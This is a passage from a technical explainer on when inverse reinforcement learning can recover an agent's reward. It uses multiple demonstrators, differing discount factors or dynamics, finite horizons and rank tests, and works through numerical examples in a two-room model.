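When no such measurements exist, theory may still support weaker restrictions, such as that costs are not negative. If the simulated firm's entry cost and fixed cost must both be at least zero, the entry cost can be anywhere from 0 to 113.5, and the predicted rate of entry after a 10% subsidy can be anywhere from 87.5% to 99.8%. An analyst can report this whole range instead of picking one value. *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, provides methods for calculating such ranges and accounting for sampling error in them.

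## What further evidence lets the data, and not the features, fix the reward?

Land prices resolved an ambiguity that behaviour alone could not resolve. An analyst without such measurements can instead observe agents pursuing the same reward in different environments. A shaping term depends on the discount factor and the transition probabilities, so a change to the reward that doesn't affect behaviour in one environment usually affects it in another.

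The rewards that fit a demonstrator are its true reward r plus any member of the shaping subspace for its environment. If two demonstrators share r but act in environments with subspaces U₁ and U₂, a reward fits both only if its difference from r lies in both subspaces. Both subspaces always contain the constants, so the two demonstrators can determine r only up to a constant at best. Cao and colleagues call two environments "value-distinguishing" if a shaping term for one can equal a shaping term for the other only when at least one of the two functions ψ is constant. They prove that demonstrators in two such environments determine their shared reward up to a constant.

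### A more patient demonstrator

Suppose a second demonstrator in the two rooms also gets 1 for each step in y but has a discount factor of 0.9, while the original demonstrator's is 0.5. We can call the second demonstrator patient and the original one impatient. The patient demonstrator heads for y 71.1% of the time, as the presence reward predicted, whereas the arrival reward predicted 62.2%. About 230 recorded choices give an 80% chance of rejecting the arrival reward at the 5% level.

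The patient demonstrator also rules out every other rival. The rewards that fit the impatient demonstrator all consist of a constant, plus some amount α for being in y, plus some amount β for arriving there. Under such a reward, the log-odds of heading for y are αγ + β. These log-odds are 0.5 for the impatient demonstrator and 0.9 for the patient one, so

0.5α + β = 0.5

0.9α + β = 0.9

The only solution is α = 1 and β = 0, which is the true reward. The analyst didn't have to choose any features to find it.

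Rolland and colleagues restate Cao and colleagues' condition as a rank test. With |S| states, placing the shaping columns for both environments side by side gives a matrix with 2|S| columns. The two demonstrators determine the reward up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. In the two rooms, the columns are (0.5, 1, 0, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5, 1) for the impatient demonstrator, and (0.1, 1, 0, −0.9) and (0, −0.9, 0.1, 1) for the patient one. Each pair sums to a constant vector, so one of the four columns is redundant. The other three are independent, so the rank is 3, as the test requires.

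If only the discount factor differs, the test reduces to a condition on the transition probabilities. Suppose some reward is a shaping term under both discount factors, with ψ₁ for γ₁ and ψ₂ for γ₂. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives

ψ₁(s) − ψ₂(s) = E[γ₁ψ₁(s′) − γ₂ψ₂(s′)]

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so γ₁ψ₁ − γ₂ψ₂ must have the same expected value at the next state whichever action the agent takes. If only constant functions have this property, then γ₁ψ₁ − γ₂ψ₂ equals some constant c, and so does ψ₁ − ψ₂. Substituting ψ₂ = ψ₁ − c gives (γ₁ − γ₂)ψ₁ = c(1 − γ₂), so ψ₁ is constant too.

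Rolland and colleagues note that this is the condition under which a single demonstrator determines a state-only reward up to a constant. An analyst with one demonstrator has to assume that the reward is state-only, but with two discount factors the analyst can recover the reward in the same environment without that assumption.

Data from experts acting under different dynamics can also fix the reward. Rolland and colleagues generated random transition matrices with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was the required 35 in all 100 trials. In a grid with 100 cells, they recovered an action-dependent reward up to a constant from two experts, whose moves were random 20% and 40% of the time respectively.

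### Features with two demonstrators

Rolland and colleagues also give a test for analysts who still want to use features. If the d features are linearly independent, the weights are unique when no nonzero combination of the features is a shaping term in both environments. Rolland and colleagues check this with a larger matrix, which must have rank 2|S| + d. If the features can express a constant reward, the highest possible rank is one lower, and reaching it makes the reward unique up to a constant.

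The features "being in y" and "next room is y" pass this test, with a rank of 6, although either demonstrator alone would leave a line of best weights. The dual loss for two demonstrators is the sum of their separate losses, so the Hessians also add, and a direction is flat for the sum only if it is flat for both. The flat direction is (1, −0.5) for the impatient demonstrator and (1, −0.9) for the patient one. These directions differ, so the combined Hessian at the true weights has two positive eigenvalues, 4.27 and 0.036, and the minimum is unique.

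Uniqueness by itself is still weak evidence. With "next room is y" as the only feature, the combined loss also has exactly one minimum, at a weight of 0.83. But at that weight, the model predicts that both demonstrators head for y 69.6% of the time, which is wrong for both. Fitting the demonstrators separately gives weights of 0.5 and 0.9, which shows that this feature doesn't describe a shared reward. With only one demonstrator, the fit was perfect, so this problem wasn't visible.

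### A known end date

One demonstrator can provide similar evidence if it stops after a known number of steps. It values the future differently with ten steps left than with one left, so its behaviour at different times is like that of several experts with different horizons.

The end date helps only if the reward is the same at every step. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) show that if rewards can vary over time, shaping is just as possible over a finite horizon, with a separate ψ for each step. If the reward cannot vary, the shaping term must also be the same at every step. At the last step there is no future, so the term is just ψ(s) and does not depend on the action. One step earlier, the term is another function of the state minus γ times the expected ψ at the next state. The two can be equal only if every action from a given state leads to the same expected ψ. In the two rooms, ψ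 must therefore be constant, and two steps starting from x are enough to determine the reward up to a constant.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version with two conditions. The first is that the agent can reach every state in the same number of steps. For the second, each sequence of actions gives a vector of the expected discounted time spent in each state, and there must be as many linearly independent vectors as there are states. Shehab and colleagues point out that the time needed to check this directly grows exponentially with the horizon, and they give a linear-algebra test that runs in polynomial time.

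They applied it to a 5 by 5 grid with a horizon of 15 steps, where each move succeeded 90% of the time and otherwise took the agent to a random neighbouring cell or left it where it was. The policy determined the reward up to a constant from every starting cell, but it no longer did when they removed the possibility of staying in the same cell. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, an agent that must move at every step alternates between black and white. The starting cell therefore fixes how much time it spends on each colour, so its behaviour can't show whether it prefers white cells.

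Walls can have a similar effect. In one version, the agent could leave a strip of cells but never enter it from outside. In another, a wall forced an agent starting in the bottom-left corner to move up the left column before it could turn. In both cases, many different rewards for the affected cells gave the same behaviour.

Shehab and colleagues then used the walled grid to test features based on the distances to a burger joint and a charging station. These features made the reward exactly recoverable in three of the four layouts and recoverable up to a constant in the other. The end date had determined the reward in the open grid, but in the walled grid the features supply the information that the behaviour doesn't, so recovering the reward again depends on having the right features.

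The analyst also has to know what reward the agent receives at the end. Suppose the impatient demonstrator gets one more reward of 1 if it finishes in y. It then heads for y 62.2% of the time at every step, including the last. An analyst who assumes no final reward will wrongly conclude that the agent gets 0.5 for arriving in y and nothing for being there, even though this answer fits the data perfectly and is unique up to a constant.

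### Environments that barely differ

Two environments can pass the rank test and still be too similar to be useful. Cao and colleagues warn that the stability of the result depends on how close the linear system is to failing the test.

In the two rooms, the weight on being in y is the difference between the demonstrators' log-odds divided by the difference between their discount factors. With 1,000 choices from each demonstrator and discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, this weight has a standard error of 0.24. If the discount factors are 0.5 and 0.51, the rank is still 3, but the standard error is 9.2, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the weight.

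*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a more dramatic example with two states, again called x and y. The expert earns 1 for each step in y, and the discount factor is 0.9. In one environment, the expert lands in x 75% of the time whatever it does. In the other, it lands in x 25% of the time, except that one action taken in x slightly raises this chance. The pair of environments passes the rank test however small the increase is. But the expert's actions barely affect where it lands in either environment, so a reward of −1 for each step in y fits its behaviour almost perfectly.

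Now suppose an agent uses that reversed reward in a third environment, where it can choose to stay in x or move to y, and can never leave y. It moves only about 4% of the time, whereas the expert would move 79% of the time. Measured by the true reward plus entropy, the agent loses 4.81 out of a possible 16.2. (The paper's formula for this environment names the wrong state, but its numbers match this version.)

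Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore propose measuring the angle between the two shaping subspaces. Constants belong to both, so the smallest angle is always zero, and the useful one is the next smallest, called the second principal angle. In the two rooms it is 15.4° for discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, but only 0.46° for 0.5 and 0.51. Keeping the discount factor at 0.5 and swapping the two actions in x gives 36.9°.

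They prove that if both experts are nearly optimal for the learned reward, the reward transfers to any dynamics with an error of at most

(fitting error) / (constant × sin²(θ/2))

where θ is the second principal angle. The constant can be tiny, because with ordinary entropy it shrinks exponentially as 1/(1 − γ) grows, and they acknowledge that the result describes the worst case. Their experiments do show the predicted pattern. With two experts in a grid, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind, stronger winds increased the angle. The learned reward was then closer to the true one and worked better in a grid with a south wind.

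Another problem is that errors in the transition probabilities can make the rank test misleading. If an analyst estimates the same environment twice, sampling noise will make the two estimates differ slightly, and the pair may pass the test even though there is only one environment. Rolland and colleagues show that if each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one in spectral norm, the test result is reliable as long as the second-smallest singular value of the stacked matrix exceeds ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor, where |A| is the number of actions.

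### What no number of demonstrators can reveal

Some ambiguities remain however many environments the analyst observes. In the earlier weather example, suppose the agent gets an extra reward g(w) in weather w. Let ψ(w) be the expected discounted total of these extra rewards, starting from weather w. Then g(w) = ψ(w) − γ E[ψ(w′)], which is a shaping term. This works for any discount factor and any climate, so g belongs to every environment's shaping subspace. This is why Rolland and colleagues' negative result about variables like weather holds for any number of experts.

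They illustrate this with a standard model of corporate investment. The state consists of a firm's capital and its productivity, which the firm can't influence. With 400 states, passing the test requires a rank of 799. Two experts facing different productivity shocks gave a rank of only 552, which leaves 248 dimensions of the reward undetermined. Adding three features (output, capital after depreciation and investment) raised the rank of the larger matrix to 803, the value needed for exact recovery. As in the earlier 36-cell grid, the experimenters had built the reward from these features.

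The rank tests also miss one ambiguity, because they treat the reward as a fixed table of states and actions. If the reward instead depends on the state the agent reaches next, behavior under new dynamics can't distinguish a reward for arriving in state y from a reward for being there. To tell them apart, the analyst needs behavior observed under a second discount factor.

### Predicting without knowing the reward

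An analyst who only wants to predict behaviour in one new environment may not need to resolve every ambiguity in the reward. If every reward in both U₁ and U₂ is also in the new environment's shaping subspace, all rewards that fit the two demonstrators lead to the same predicted behaviour there. Rolland and colleagues express this as another rank condition and prove that it is necessary and sufficient.

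For example, a preference for certain weather doesn't change the agent's behaviour in any new climate, as long as the agent still can't affect the weather. In Rolland and colleagues' windy grid, with 400 states, four experts facing different wind patterns were enough to predict behaviour under any other wind pattern, although the reward remained undetermined. In the investment model, two experts were enough to predict behaviour when productivity shocks were at least 15 times as large.

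Transfer can also work in only one direction. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grids with the same features but different layouts. A reward learned in the first grid works in both. The second grid's layout leaves more rewards possible, so a reward learned there may fail in the first.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) showed that exact transfer to all nearby dynamics is impossible with a single demonstrator and no restriction on the reward. Their 2024 paper shows that approximate transfer is still possible. For a bounded set of rewards, the error is small if the learned reward fits well and the largest principal angle between the old and new environments is small. This is reassuring for minor changes, such as slightly slipperier floors, but not for swapped actions.

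In the newest work, the learner chooses where to watch the expert. Villin and colleagues use the Hessian to measure how much the learner could learn from each available environment, and request the next demonstration where the most useful information is missing. Their bound on the loss under dynamics that were not available during learning has one part that shrinks as demonstrations accumulate and another that comes from weight directions that are flat in every available environment. More data from those environments cannot reduce the second part.

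In one experiment, they used random environments with 20 states and 5 actions and collected 100 demonstrations from a varied set of ten. They then measured each learned reward's worst loss over 1,000 new environments. It was 0.244 when all the demonstrations came from one environment, 0.196 when the learner cycled through all ten, and 0.126 when the learner chose the environments from the start. The version covered by their guarantees, which cycles through the environments before it starts choosing, had a worst loss of 0.136.

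In another experiment, the learner chose among 100 mazes and often picked ones in which the agent could not reach any goal. These mazes were useful because the expert wandered at random in them, which showed that it had no preference among the ordinary cells. The learner did as well with 20 demonstrations when it chose the mazes as it did with 100 when it cycled through them.

### What the demonstrators must have in common

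All these results assume that the demonstrators share one reward, and that the analyst knows their discount factors and how random their choices are. These assumptions are realistic in a laboratory, where Villin and colleagues suggest changing the mass or friction of objects a person moves with a robot. They are less realistic for two investors who trade in different markets. Rolland and colleagues suggest following one expert as the environment changes, which makes a shared reward more plausible, as long as the expert's tastes don't change too.

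The table shows what happens in the two rooms if one of these assumptions is wrong. In every row, the impatient demonstrator is unchanged, and the analyst believes that the other demonstrator has the same reward, a discount factor of 0.9 and a temperature of 1.

| What is true of the other demonstrator | Heads for y | Inferred reward for being in y | Inferred reward for arriving in y |
|---|---|---|---|
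| The analyst is right | 71.1% | 1 | 0 |
| It gets 2 for being in y | 85.8% | 3.25 | −1.125 |
| Its temperature is 2 | 61.1% | −0.125 | 0.5625 |
| Its discount factor is 0.7 | 66.8% | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In each row, the inferred reward is unique up to a constant and fits both demonstrators perfectly. In the third row, the analyst even concludes that the agents slightly dislike being in y.

The data allow one check. Two demonstrators provide four free probabilities, and a reward has only three free numbers apart from a constant, so one restriction is left to test. The difference between the log-odds of leaving x and the log-odds of staying in y must be the same for both demonstrators. This check would detect, for example, a second demonstrator that also disliked walking between rooms. But the difference is zero for both demonstrators in every row of the table, so the data pass.

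A third demonstrator allows a stronger check. If all three share a reward, their log-odds of heading for y must lie on a straight line when plotted against their discount factors. In the second row, this means that a demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.7 should head for y 76.0% of the time. If that demonstrator instead gets 1 for being in y, as the impatient one does, it will head there only 66.8% of the time, and the analyst will learn that at least one assumption is false.
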